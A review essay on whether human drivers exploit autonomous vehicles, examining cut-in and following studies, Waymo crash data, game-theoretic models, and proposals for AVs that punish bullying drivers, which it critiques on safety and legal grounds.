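These explanations can all be true at once. For example, a driver who exploits an AV by cutting in front of it must trust it to some extent not to hit them.

### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for signs of human drivers exploiting AVs in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They wrote a program to detect cut-ins and compared those in front of Waymo's AV with those in front of other vehicles within 75 metres of it. They measured each gap from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind it, at the moment the car entered the lane.

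| | In front of an AV | In front of an HDV |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, passive vehicle at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the passive vehicle | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
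| Median minimum distance | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

The two-metre difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the distributions overlap a lot. In a random pair of cut-ins, one of each kind, the gap in front of the AV would be shorter about 57% of the time.

If the exploitation hypothesis is right, drivers who count on an AV to brake should be especially willing to take gaps under 5 metres, yet these were less common in front of AVs. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents such gaps from lasting, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because they measured the gap at entry, when the AV had had little time to react. Slow traffic is a simpler explanation. The researchers kept only recordings in which the AV held at least 18 km/h for five seconds, but did not apply this condition to the other passive vehicles. Some of those may have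 been crawling in a queue, where people often squeeze into very short gaps.

The comparison at 40–65 km/h partly corrects for speed, and the difference hardly shrinks. But it leaves out most of the data and does not control for road type, traffic density or the space between the passive vehicle and the car ahead of it. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that density may still distort the result. They also point out that the AV keeps a larger following distance, which may itself make shorter gaps possible.

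Alhuraish and colleagues describe drivers as approaching the AV at a higher closing speed, and take this as support for the idea that drivers exploit AVs. But in their data, the car cutting in was usually faster than the car behind it, so it was pulling away. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of an AV, the AV was not closing on the other car. If the cars keep their median speeds, the 7.58-metre gap in front of the AV grows to about 11.4 metres after two seconds, and the 9.57-metre gap in front of the HDV grows to about 11.7 metres. Most of the difference in gaps may therefore come from drivers who were passing the AV quickly and moved over a little sooner.

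The study also replays one cut-in as a representative case. The other vehicle braked after entering the lane, and the AV was closing on it at 3 m/s with a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds. This was dangerous, but the AV was closing in only 8.6% of cases. The median time-to-collision in those cases was 10.2 seconds, not significantly different from the figure for HDVs.

The study defines minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance during the lane change, so it cannot be larger than the gap at entry. But the reported median minimum distance is larger than the median entry gap, by 4.5 metres for AVs and 3.6 metres for HDVs. Each difference is close to the length of a car, so the program may have measured one distance between bumpers and the other between the centres of the vehicles. An error of this size could account for much of the two-metre result if it differed even slightly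 between AVs and HDVs.

The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's 0.5-second minimum. The lane changes that Chung and colleagues found in the same dataset averaged about four seconds. Even if the 0.6 seconds covers only the part after a car crosses the line, the car would have to swerve violently to reach the middle of the lane in that time. The program may have counted some vehicles that never changed lanes. It measured positions along a straight line in the direction the AV was facing, so on a bend, a car that stayed in its own lane could appear to change lanes.

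Like Chung and colleagues' data, the recorded cut-ins leave out failed attempts. If human drivers close short gaps more often than AVs do, successful cut-ins in front of AVs will include more short gaps, even if the drivers cutting in are equally bold with both.

Finally, many of these AVs probably had a person in the driver's seat. The dataset dates from before 2021, and Waymo drove no driverless miles in San Francisco until 2022, according to the mileage figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Other drivers could see the roof sensors, but they could often see someone at the wheel too. The study is therefore weak evidence that people exploit AVs, although its main finding may well be correct.

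### Following an automated vehicle

A driver behind an automated vehicle gains little from its willingness to yield. If people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones, trust or traffic conditions are more likely reasons than an attempt to exploit that willingness.

Several studies have found that drivers keep shorter headways behind AVs. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises this research, including an experiment in which people felt more comfortable following an automated Chevrolet Bolt and kept closer to it. In other studies, drivers behind AVs also had less erratic speeds and a longer time-to-collision. These results suggest that the shorter headways may not be more dangerous. Drivers have little time to react at a short headway, but they need to react less often if the car in front rarely brakes hard.

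Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, question whether people changed their behaviour at all. They used recordings from AVs operated by the ride-hailing company Lyft to test three other explanations for shorter headways.

Drivers following AVs may have been in different situations from drivers following HDVs. Suppose people keep 1.5 seconds behind the car in front at a steady speed and 2.5 seconds behind when pulling away from a light. If 80% of the recordings behind AVs are at a steady speed but only 50% of those behind HDVs are, the average headway is 1.7 seconds behind AVs and 2.0 seconds behind HDVs, even though every driver has the same habits.

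AVs may also vary their speed less, which makes it easier for the driver behind to keep a steady, short distance. They may accelerate more gently too, so that the car behind catches up.

Jiao and colleagues compared similar situations and ran simulations, and found that all three reasons contributed to the shorter headways. Under the last two, people follow AVs more closely, but they would presumably do the same behind a human who drove as steadily. *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, by Lu, Tan and Zhang, reaches a similar conclusion from Waymo data. It found that people followed AVs and HDVs by the same basic mechanism, although drivers behind AVs were less sensitive to deceleration. Following became more stable, mainly because the AV's own speed fluctuated less, but it did not become safer.

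A change in traffic can also make people look more cautious. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the vehicles generated. As the share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers followed trucks more often, not because they became more careful. They spent 8% of their following time behind trucks at the lowest share and 48% at the highest, and they always kept further back from trucks than from cars. The totals are what one would expect if, at every share, drivers were within 1.5 seconds for about 31% of their time behind cars and 5% of their time behind trucks. The study cannot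 show how much of the extra distance was because the trucks were automated, since people may keep just as far from trucks with human drivers.

In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) had participants follow a lead vehicle in a simulator. The lead vehicle looked like an AV or an HDV and drove like one or the other, in all four combinations. This design can help separate the effect of people's expectations about AVs from the effect of how AVs actually move. The researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to the participants' driving and found that people following AVs kept shorter safe headways and stopped closer behind them in a queue.

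### The same car with a different label

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) varied only whether a real car looked automated. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet three-kilometre road in the Netherlands, where they met a Toyota Prius. The Prius looked ordinary in some runs, and in others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. The same professional driver drove it in every run, keeping his hands low on the wheel when it was made to look like an AV.

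Each participant first waited in a parking area as the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still pull out in front of it, which gave his critical gap. He then followed the Prius at up to 60 km/h until it slowed down, which prompted him to overtake.

Drivers had shorter critical gaps when the Prius looked automated (p = 0.001). Following distances did not differ overall, because half the drivers stayed further behind the "AV" and half stayed closer. The car and driver were the same in both conditions, so differences in traffic or braking cannot explain the shorter critical gaps, which must have come from what the participants expected of an AV.

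Before their last three runs with the "AV", the drivers read a short text about it. One version described it as a safe vehicle that avoids risks and predicts other road users accurately. The other warned that it could not always detect its surroundings. Drivers who read the positive text reduced their average critical gap from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds (p = 0.042). The change among those who read the negative text, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds, was not significant. Drivers who read the positive text also moved back in closer to the "AV" after overtaking, with an average headway of 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7.

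The effect of the text is less certain than the effect of the label. Drivers always read the text late in the experiment, and some were already moving back in closer with each encounter, so practice could explain the result. The group with the negative text had just as much practice, which helps to rule out this explanation, but each group had only eight or nine drivers and the difference between the groups was not significant.

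Soni and colleagues point out that behaviour changed only where the "AV" would be behind the participant and responsible for keeping a safe distance. Nothing changed when the participant was behind and had that responsibility. This is consistent with people expecting an AV to maintain the gap, but it doesn't show whether they were exploiting its caution or trusting its competence, because the positive text described the AV as both cautious and competent. Participants with more trust in the "AV" accepted shorter gaps, but on average participants trusted it no more than they trusted the ordinary car.

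Lowering a hand also carries no risk, since no participant had to pull out in front of the Prius. A critical gap of 7.6 seconds at 40 km/h is about 84 metres, which is very different from the conflicts at the end of a ramp. The participants knew which vehicle was supposed to be automated because the researchers had shown them pictures, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. Soni and colleagues also cite a simulator study of motorway driving by Fuest and colleagues in which marking the AV made no difference.

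They also cite a simulator study of on-ramps by Rad and colleagues. Drivers accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter when groups of AVs had the leftmost of three lanes to themselves, but not when the AVs were mixed with other traffic. If drivers were exploiting the AVs, one would expect shorter gaps in mixed traffic, where merging drivers meet AVs, and not when the AVs are two lanes away. The drivers may have been copying the short distances between the AVs, or the remaining lanes may have been more crowded.

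### Changing only what people believe

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, varied what people were told about an AV but not how it behaved. Eleven participants used a keyboard to steer a simulated car, starting level with the AV at 18 km/h, and had 100 metres to change into its lane. They had already driven many similar encounters. The researchers told them that the AV would use a model of their own driving, built from those encounters and made more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, but the AV always made room.

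Participants who expected an AV more aggressive than themselves consistently merged behind it, and those who expected a less aggressive one merged ahead. Geary and colleagues take this as support for their model, "augmented altruism", in which a driver's generosity depends on the other's. Each driver has an altruism coefficient from 0 to 1. If α is the driver's own coefficient and β is the other's, the driver weights the two rewards as follows:

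own reward: (1 − α) / (1 − αβ)

other's reward: α(1 − β) / (1 − αβ).

A driver with α = 0.5 weights both rewards equally when meeting a completely selfish vehicle (β = 0), gives two-thirds of the weight to their own reward when β = 0.5, and counts only their own reward when the vehicle is completely altruistic (β = 1). The model therefore predicts that even fairly generous people will exploit altruistic vehicles.

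The experiment's results can be explained without such a model, however. In the merge table from the second section, a completely selfish active driver merges if the passive vehicle is likely enough to yield and waits if it is not. Being told that the AV is aggressive lowers the driver's estimate of that likelihood, which is reason enough to merge behind it. The experiment also had no human opponent for comparison, so although it shows that people take more room from a vehicle they believe to be passive, it does not show whether they would treat a passive human the same way.

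### Cautious vehicles of either kind

Zhang, Awad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic*, used an online survey to compare people's choices when the other vehicle was automated and when it was human-driven. Participants chose whether to cooperate or defect in driving situations based on Chicken and on a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from cooperation but each player can leave it to others. The other vehicle's driving style was either aggressive or conservative.

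People defected more against conservative vehicles. This effect of driving style was stronger when the other vehicle was an AV, and it was also stronger in the game of Chicken. Automation alone made less difference: only people with a moderate driving style defected more against AVs than against HDVs. Much of the apparent exploitation of AVs may therefore be exploitation of cautious driving, which would also affect timid human drivers. The effect may be stronger for AVs because people think a conservative AV is less likely than a conservative human to lose patience. However, these were survey answers, so respondents did not risk an accident or another driver's anger.

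In a 2025 driving-simulator study, Zhang, Wu and Mubbala also found that people were more likely to exploit conservative AVs. When travelling side by side with an aggressive AV, people gave way more, but their manoeuvres were riskier, with a shorter time-to-collision and more abrupt sideways movements. Making AVs more assertive to discourage exploitation may therefore reduce safety, a trade-off discussed in the next section.

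Averages can also hide differences between drivers. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a higher share of AVs led to more aggressive decisions and behaviour among some types of driver but had no significant effect on defensive ones. Soni and colleagues describe a field test in China by Zhao and colleagues in which ten people followed an AV. Those who believed in the technology kept shorter headways than they did behind a human-driven vehicle, sceptics kept longer ones, and neutral drivers kept about the same. The average headway in a study would therefore depend on its mix of enthusiasts and sceptics. Twelve of Soni and colleagues' 18 participants worked in science, technology or engineering, which may have made them more trusting than most drivers.

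All of these experiments were short, and exploitation may take time to develop as people learn what AVs do. Reddy argues, in a proposition attached to the thesis *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, that simulator studies of behavioural adaptation are useful only if they examine long-term change. This seems too strict, because a short experiment can still show what people already expect of AVs, as Soni and colleagues' did.

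### Data that could separate the explanations

An operator could repeat the label experiment on public roads by giving some AVs obvious markings, making others look as ordinary as possible, and assigning the two versions at random to the same routes and times of day. Both versions would meet the same traffic and drive the same way. If people cut in at shorter distances in front of the marked cars, their beliefs about AVs would have to be the reason.

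An experiment comparing marked and unmarked automated vehicles (AVs) could rule out differences in traffic but could not separate exploitation from trust, because drivers may take a marking to mean both that a car will yield and that it brakes well. To separate them, researchers would also need to measure how hard each driver made the AV brake. Suppose one driver enters a gap of 8 metres while travelling 2 m/s faster than the AV, and another enters the same gap while travelling 3 m/s slower. The AV does not need to brake for the first, but it has to brake for the second at about 0.6 m/s² just to avoid contact, and harder to regain a safe distance. If people cut in front of marked AVs at shorter distances only when they are pulling away, they are probably judging the risk sensibly. If they also make marked AVs brake more often or harder, exploitation becomes more likely.

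Surveys of the same drivers would also help, because recordings don't show drivers' reasons. A driver who says "it will let me in" has a different reason from one who says "it won't hit me", though such answers could be unreliable.

The AVs would also need to record the gaps that drivers rejected. If a driver travels beside an AV for ten seconds with the indicator on and then drops back, that refusal is as informative about the driver's critical gap as a completed cut-in. An AV's sensors can observe this easily. They are less suited to observing how people treat HDVs, because their view of two other cars interacting is often partly blocked. An operator could solve this by having people drive some of the same sensor-equipped cars, without markings, on the same routes. The data would then show whether people treat AVs differently because of how they look or because of how they drive.

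### Shorter gaps and crashes

If people took unsafe gaps around AVs, it should eventually appear in crash data. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in that time.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
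|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead, two vehicles | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Sideswipe | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |

Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. This estimate is based on only 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The confidence interval runs from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more, so the data do not rule out equal rates, but they make it unlikely that people rear-end Waymo's cars much more often than they rear-end each other.

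Waymo's cars were the ones hit from behind in 13 of their 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, or 87%. For human drivers as a whole the share is 50%, because each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's share is so high mainly because its cars hit the vehicle ahead only twice. A high share can therefore give the wrong impression that people drive dangerously around AVs.

The 40% figure also concerns drivers behind AVs, so it is more relevant to the shorter headways than to cut-ins. Cutting in too close is more likely to cause a sideswipe or make the AV hit the other car from behind. Waymo's rates for both types of crash were much lower than human drivers'. If people do leave AVs less room, the AVs seem to have handled it on these roads.

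Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, so the researchers excluded interstates and freeways from the human figures as well. The results therefore do not cover merging from an on-ramp. The remaining roads also differed between the two groups. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the mileage figures do not show how much each group drove on such roads.

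Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the description of each AV crash and excluded those they judged a reasonable person would not have reported. This removed 78% of the 736 incidents, across all companies, that were real crashes and involved automated driving on a public road. They would probably have excluded a crash in which a driver followed an AV too closely and tapped its bumper, so the comparison could miss an increase in minor collisions.

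A low crash rate is equally consistent with drivers justifiably trusting AVs and with drivers exploiting them. Drivers who correctly judge that an AV needs less room would not hit it more often, and neither would drivers who cut in, if the AV always brakes in time. When drivers exploit it this way, the AV mostly loses time, which crash reports don't record.

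## Repeated encounters and learned behaviour

Two strangers who meet at a ramp will probably never meet again, so neither can return a favour or a slight. *Traffic Games* (Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens, 2016) leaves direct reciprocity out of its traffic model for this reason. They point out that the same two drivers are likely to interact repeatedly only in dense traffic, when few people change lanes.

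AVs differ from human drivers because the cars in a fleet usually run the same software. Someone who meets a different AV from the same fleet on each of ten mornings has in effect met the same driver ten times, and can tell friends what to expect. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, a simulator study by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, calls for long-term observation, which the short experiments in the previous section could not provide. Until such data exist, the main evidence comes from models.

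### How pushing in could spread

Evolutionary game theory describes a population in which strategies spread when they pay better than the alternatives. Biologists developed it for animals that inherit their behaviour, but drivers can copy each other or repeat what worked last time. A common formula is the replicator equation. If x is the share of drivers who push in, then

dx/dt = r x(1 − x)(payoff from pushing in − payoff from waiting),

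where r is the speed of learning. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when almost everyone already behaves the same way.

In the merge table from the second section, an active driver facing an AV that always yields gets 3 from merging and −1 from waiting, a difference of 4. Suppose that at first 5% of drivers push in front of AVs and that r is 0.1 per month. The odds that a driver pushes in, x/(1 − x), then grow by about 49% a month. Half of all drivers push in after a little over seven months, and 95% after just under fifteen.

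Drivers can treat AVs differently only if they can recognise them. Otherwise, they have to treat all passive vehicles alike, and pushing in is worthwhile only if enough of those vehicles yield. Suppose passive human drivers yield half the time.

| Passive vehicles | Advantage of pushing in | Time for pushing in to go from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable AVs | 4.0 | 7 months |
| 80% AVs, not recognisable | 2.6 | 11 months |
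| 50% AVs, not recognisable | 0.5 | 59 months |
| 20% AVs, not recognisable | −1.6 | never |

The tipping point for unrecognisable AVs is a share of 43%. Once more than a quarter of active drivers push in, yielding also becomes the better choice for human passive drivers, which would speed up the change. The number of months depends entirely on the invented value of r, but the ranking does not. Drivers could learn to exploit a few conspicuous AVs long before they learned to exploit many inconspicuous ones.

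### Which strategies last

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, a small group using another strategy cannot spread. Suppose E(S, T) is the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. By John Maynard Smith's definition, S is stable if, for every other strategy T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or these payoffs are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

In the first section's game of Chicken, a lone defector among cooperators does better than everyone else, and so does a lone cooperator among defectors. Neither pure strategy is stable, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

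Some work on single encounters is also called "evolutionary". *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) solves the replicator equation during one merge to choose when the AV should cut in. In *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2025), AVs adjust their strategies using past rewards. These methods are used to choose an AV's actions, whereas the models below describe a whole population of drivers.

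Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated a two-lane ring road with the lane keepers and lane changers described in the first section. They varied the share of each type and compared average speeds. On a density scale from 0 (an empty road) to 1 (a full one), a Prisoner's Dilemma appeared at 0.155 and 0.211. At 0.1, both types drove equally fast. In a jam, at 0.6, drivers still gained by changing lanes, contrary to the assumption in the first section, but there was no dilemma because filling the empty spaces helped everyone. At 0.179, between the two densities with a dilemma, lane changing was also best for everyone. "Moderate density" is therefore only a rough guide to where dilemmas occur.

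In that model, the driver behind has no choice to make. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto let this driver help or hinder the lane change. They found games resembling Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on traffic density.

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues simulated drivers who learn whether to cooperate. A cooperative driver signals, makes room for others who signal, and changes lanes only if the driver behind would not have to slow down. A defector changes lanes whenever this would not cause a crash. Each driver's probability of cooperating rises or falls by 0.01 depending on whether their last choice improved their payoff. Cooperation became common only in traffic that was dense but still moving, whatever share of drivers cooperated at the start.

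Travel times were worst in the version that gave drivers full knowledge of each other's reputations and rewarded cooperation, although it also had the fewest emergency stops. In this version, both lanes jammed at 50 vehicles per kilometre. When drivers cared only about their own speed, traffic moved faster but they braked hard more often. Chung and colleagues object that these results depend heavily on the lane-changing rules assumed for each type. They similarly criticise a 2021 model by Rahmati and Talebpour, which applied evolutionary game theory to mixed traffic, for using assumed payoffs for AVs and HDVs.

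### Whether polite AVs can survive

AVs can also spread or die out, through sales. Bitar, Watling and Romano (2022), in *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, argue that an AV with a good strategy for each encounter may still fail if HDVs do better on average. In their example, two vehicles compete for priority, and each can "facilitate" or "escalate". Escalating costs more, and AVs have lower costs because nobody has to concentrate on driving. If an AV and an HDV both escalate, the human is assumed to get 80% of the benefit of priority. People therefore always escalate against AVs, and AVs always give way. The average payoffs are:

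| | Against an AV | Against an HDV |
|---|---|---|
| **AV** | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| **HDV** | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The first AVs meet almost only HDVs and get a payoff of −0.20, while HDVs get −0.15, so AVs fail to spread. The payoffs are invented and the initial difference is only 0.05, so a slightly cheaper AV would reverse it. But human drivers gain more from exploiting AVs as AVs become more common. If an AV lost 0.10 instead of 0.20 each time a human driver pushed in, AVs would spread at first but stall at about 14% of traffic.

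Bitar and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is communication between AVs, which lets them always facilitate with each other and get a payoff of 0.30. In this example, that holds the AVs' disadvantage at 0.05 whatever their share of traffic. The second is a subsidy that shrinks as AVs spread and ends when they reach half of traffic. With both remedies, AVs settle at about half. Their share would presumably fall again if the government withdrew the subsidy altogether, since nothing else in the example offsets the remaining 0.05. People also buy cars for reasons that have little to do with who goes first at a junction, so sales may depend much less on these payoffs than the model assumes.

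### A simulation based on recorded lane changes

Chung and colleagues replaced assumed payoffs with ones they had estimated from Waymo's recordings, which have the weaknesses described in the section on recorded lane changes. They placed 400 vehicles on a 20 × 20 grid that represents who interacts with whom, not a road. Each vehicle is an AV or an HDV and either always cooperates or always defects.

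At each step, the computer picks one of the 7,636 recorded situations at random. Every vehicle plays that lane change with each of its neighbours twice, once as the active vehicle and once as the passive one, and its payoffs are averaged. It then picks a random neighbour of its own type and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)),

where E_X is its own average payoff, E_Y is the neighbour's and K is the noise. If the neighbour earned 1 more, the vehicle copies it with probability 73% at K = 1 but only 58% at K = 3. At high noise, vehicles copy worse-paid neighbours almost as often as better-paid ones.

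At the start, 51% of AVs and 42% of HDVs cooperated, the midpoints between the rates for active and passive vehicles in the recordings. AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of vehicles. The researchers ran each combination of settings 20 times and compared the results after 200 steps.

Cooperation generally rose, especially when vehicles had more neighbours to play with and learn from. When the neighbourhood extended three cells, which gives a vehicle up to 24 neighbours, all 20 runs ended with every vehicle cooperating. Less noise also increased cooperation. So did occasionally shuffling the grid, which represented drivers and AVs sharing experiences more widely. Of the three AV shares, 50% produced the most cooperation. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because both types then have enough neighbours of their own kind to copy.

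They conclude that cooperation increased for both types in every scenario. But they also report that when AVs were 20% of vehicles and the grid was never shuffled, cooperation among AVs stayed close to its starting level. Human drivers became more cooperative at every AV share, most of all when AVs were rare.

### What the simulated drivers cannot learn

The simulation cannot test whether people learn to exploit AVs, because each vehicle uses the same strategy against every opponent. In one recorded situation, an active human driver does better by defecting against a defecting HDV (0 instead of −0.14), but by cooperating with a defecting AV (0.12 instead of 0). A real driver could do both, but a simulated driver has to choose one, and for the same reason it can never learn to be considerate to people and pushy towards AVs. Letting each vehicle choose separately for AVs and HDVs would only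 increase the number of strategies from two to four.

The vehicles also have to behave the same way in both roles. In the recordings, however, human-driven vehicles cooperated more than twice as often when active as when passive, so a driver who changes lanes gently but rarely makes room may be quite typical.

Real AVs do not learn by copying the car next to them. A company can change a whole fleet's behaviour with one software update. The lack of progress among AVs at a 20% share may therefore result only from the grid, where an AV has few other AVs nearby. Like the leader in a Stackelberg game, a company can also choose software based on how it expects drivers to respond. Learning speeds would differ too, since people may need months to notice a change that reaches every car overnight. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (2026), which models altruistic AVs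 where the paths of entering and exiting traffic cross, likewise assumes that all learn at the same rate.

The recordings contain no lane changes between two AVs, so Chung and colleagues made what they call a strong assumption, that an AV's payoffs against another AV are the same as against an HDV. If AVs are spread randomly through traffic, about 4% of encounters are between two AVs when AVs make up 20% of vehicles, rising to 64% when they make up 80%. The assumption therefore matters most for the finding that nearly all AVs become cooperative at the highest AV share.

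More cooperation may not even make the simulated drivers better off. In the same recorded situation, averaging the two roles gives these payoffs for a human driver facing another:

| | Other driver cooperates | Other driver defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver cooperates** | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| **Driver defects** | −1.19 | 0 |

Cooperation spreads because it gives a driver a higher payoff whatever the other driver does. But two cooperators get −1.00 each, while two defectors get 0, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. This is only one situation, and drivers' choices cannot show whether mutual cooperation is really worse than mutual defection. The simulation nevertheless uses such payoffs to determine which neighbours appear successful.

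### A prediction that fails for human drivers

In *Evolution of Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Radvand and Talebpour (2026) ran the simulation with human drivers only. Cooperation quickly approached 100%, although the recorded rate is 42%. If the payoffs and the learning rule were both right, people should have learned to cooperate long before AVs arrived. The predicted rise in cooperation in mixed traffic may therefore have little to do with AVs.

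They blame the assumption that the two drivers choose independently, and replace it with a method from quantum game theory, used here only as mathematics. The method makes the payoff for each pair of choices a weighted average of the original payoff and the payoff for the opposite pair. With a weight of 0 on the opposite pair, the game is unchanged. At 0.5, two drivers who cooperate get the same payoff as two who defect, so the two choices are interchangeable and the population can settle at an even mix. A weight of about 0.52 reproduces the 42% rate.

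This is weak support for the method, because it fits one adjustable number to one observed number. The recordings also show little dependence between drivers' choices. Both drivers cooperated in 16.1% of lane changes between HDVs, compared with the 14.5% expected if they had chosen independently. A simpler explanation is that the simulation changed how drivers decide. With the same payoffs, the original quantal response model predicted the overall rates of cooperation well. In that model drivers respond to each situation, whereas in the simulation they follow one strategy in every situation.

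The new model treats AV behaviour as a developer's choice. It compares AVs that choose independently, AVs that coordinate by exchanging messages, and "inverted" AVs that do the opposite of what the independent ones would do. Independent AVs that cooperated produced the most cooperation when AVs were common, but when AVs were rare, inverted AVs that defected produced more cooperation overall, because human drivers responded by cooperating more. The result is only as reliable as the model, but it suggests that some resistance from AVs might improve how people drive.

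### Punishing a bully

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such resistance on people. Their AV cooperates until a driver takes advantage of it, then retaliates in the next encounter. The harshest retaliation could be dangerous and would also cost the AV a lot. They therefore look for the response that is best for the AV among those that hurt the driver enough. In the notation of the section on Stackelberg games, with the AV as leader, it chooses the action a that maximises

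U(a, b*(a)), provided that V(a, b*(a)) ≤ θ.

Here b*(a) is the driver's best response, U and V are the AV's and the driver's payoffs, and θ is a cap on the driver's payoff. Without the cap, this is an ordinary Stackelberg game.

The researchers built an online game in which an AV and a human-driven car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. In a simplified version of the game, the cap determines what the AV does:

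| Cap on the driver's earnings | AV's best strategy |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | lets the driver cross first |
| 10 to 12 cents | always crosses first, at full speed |
| under 10 cents | crosses first and blocks the bridge for a while |

The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever. With no cap on punishment, the AV would do best to cross first every time, which would make it the bully. Cooper and colleagues capped the punishment at 2 cents, which means blocking the driver for 18 seconds.

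Fifty-five Americans played 20 rounds each. For 18 of them, the AV was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. For the other 37, the AV punished bullying in the next round and resumed cooperating once they respected its right of way. This AV also sounded its horn while they bullied it and throughout each punishment.

About 15% of participants never bullied the AV. Of those who did, all 16 with the cautious AV bullied it more than once, and one described the car as "completely submissive". With the punishing AV, 14 of the 31 who tried bullying stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016). The other 17 did it again, though most stopped after a few rounds. In the cautious group, 32% of people called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the punishment group. In the punishment group, 85% called the AV's driving fair, slightly fewer than the 91% in the cautious group.

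The experiment shows that people exploit an AV that always yields and that retaliation can discourage them. It cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn. Cooper and colleagues report that without the horn, participants did not understand why the AV behaved as it did.

Participants also knew that they would meet the same car again. In the simplified game, bullying gains a driver about 2 cents, and the punishment costs 8 to 10 cents in the next round. A driver who cares only about money should avoid bullying if the chance of being punished is above 20–25%. That chance was close to 100% in the experiment, but it would be near zero on the road unless AVs recorded number plates and shared them across the fleet.

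### Punishment on a real road

Punishing a driver on a motorway could endanger people, unlike blocking a bridge in an online game. An AV could delay the driver behind it by 18 seconds by travelling at about 20 m/s instead of 25 m/s for two kilometres. If ten other cars were stuck behind that driver, they would lose a total of three minutes, and some would probably try risky overtakes. The AV's own passenger would also be delayed. Cooper and colleagues leave open how punishment would work alongside an AV's built-in safety rules. Their method is also far from ready for traffic, since a bridge game with only 16 arrangements of the cars needed a decision tree with 2.6 million nodes.

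Obstructing traffic without good reason is an offence in many places, and teaching another driver a lesson is unlikely to count as a good reason. Under the Highway Code, British drivers should also never sound the horn aggressively.

An AV would also punish innocent drivers. Suppose 5% of drivers bully it, and it detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Almost half of the drivers it punishes would then be innocent. Some may have been distracted or reaching the end of a ramp. In the bridge game, by contrast, the rules were clear and the AV punished only participants who had bullied it.

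Bitar and colleagues reject punishment as a reaction to a more fundamental problem and doubt that it would work in the long term. They mention other proposals, including loud sirens, water pistols and programming AVs to have a small chance of causing a collision. The last would turn a safety feature into a threat to everyone nearby, including the AV's passengers.

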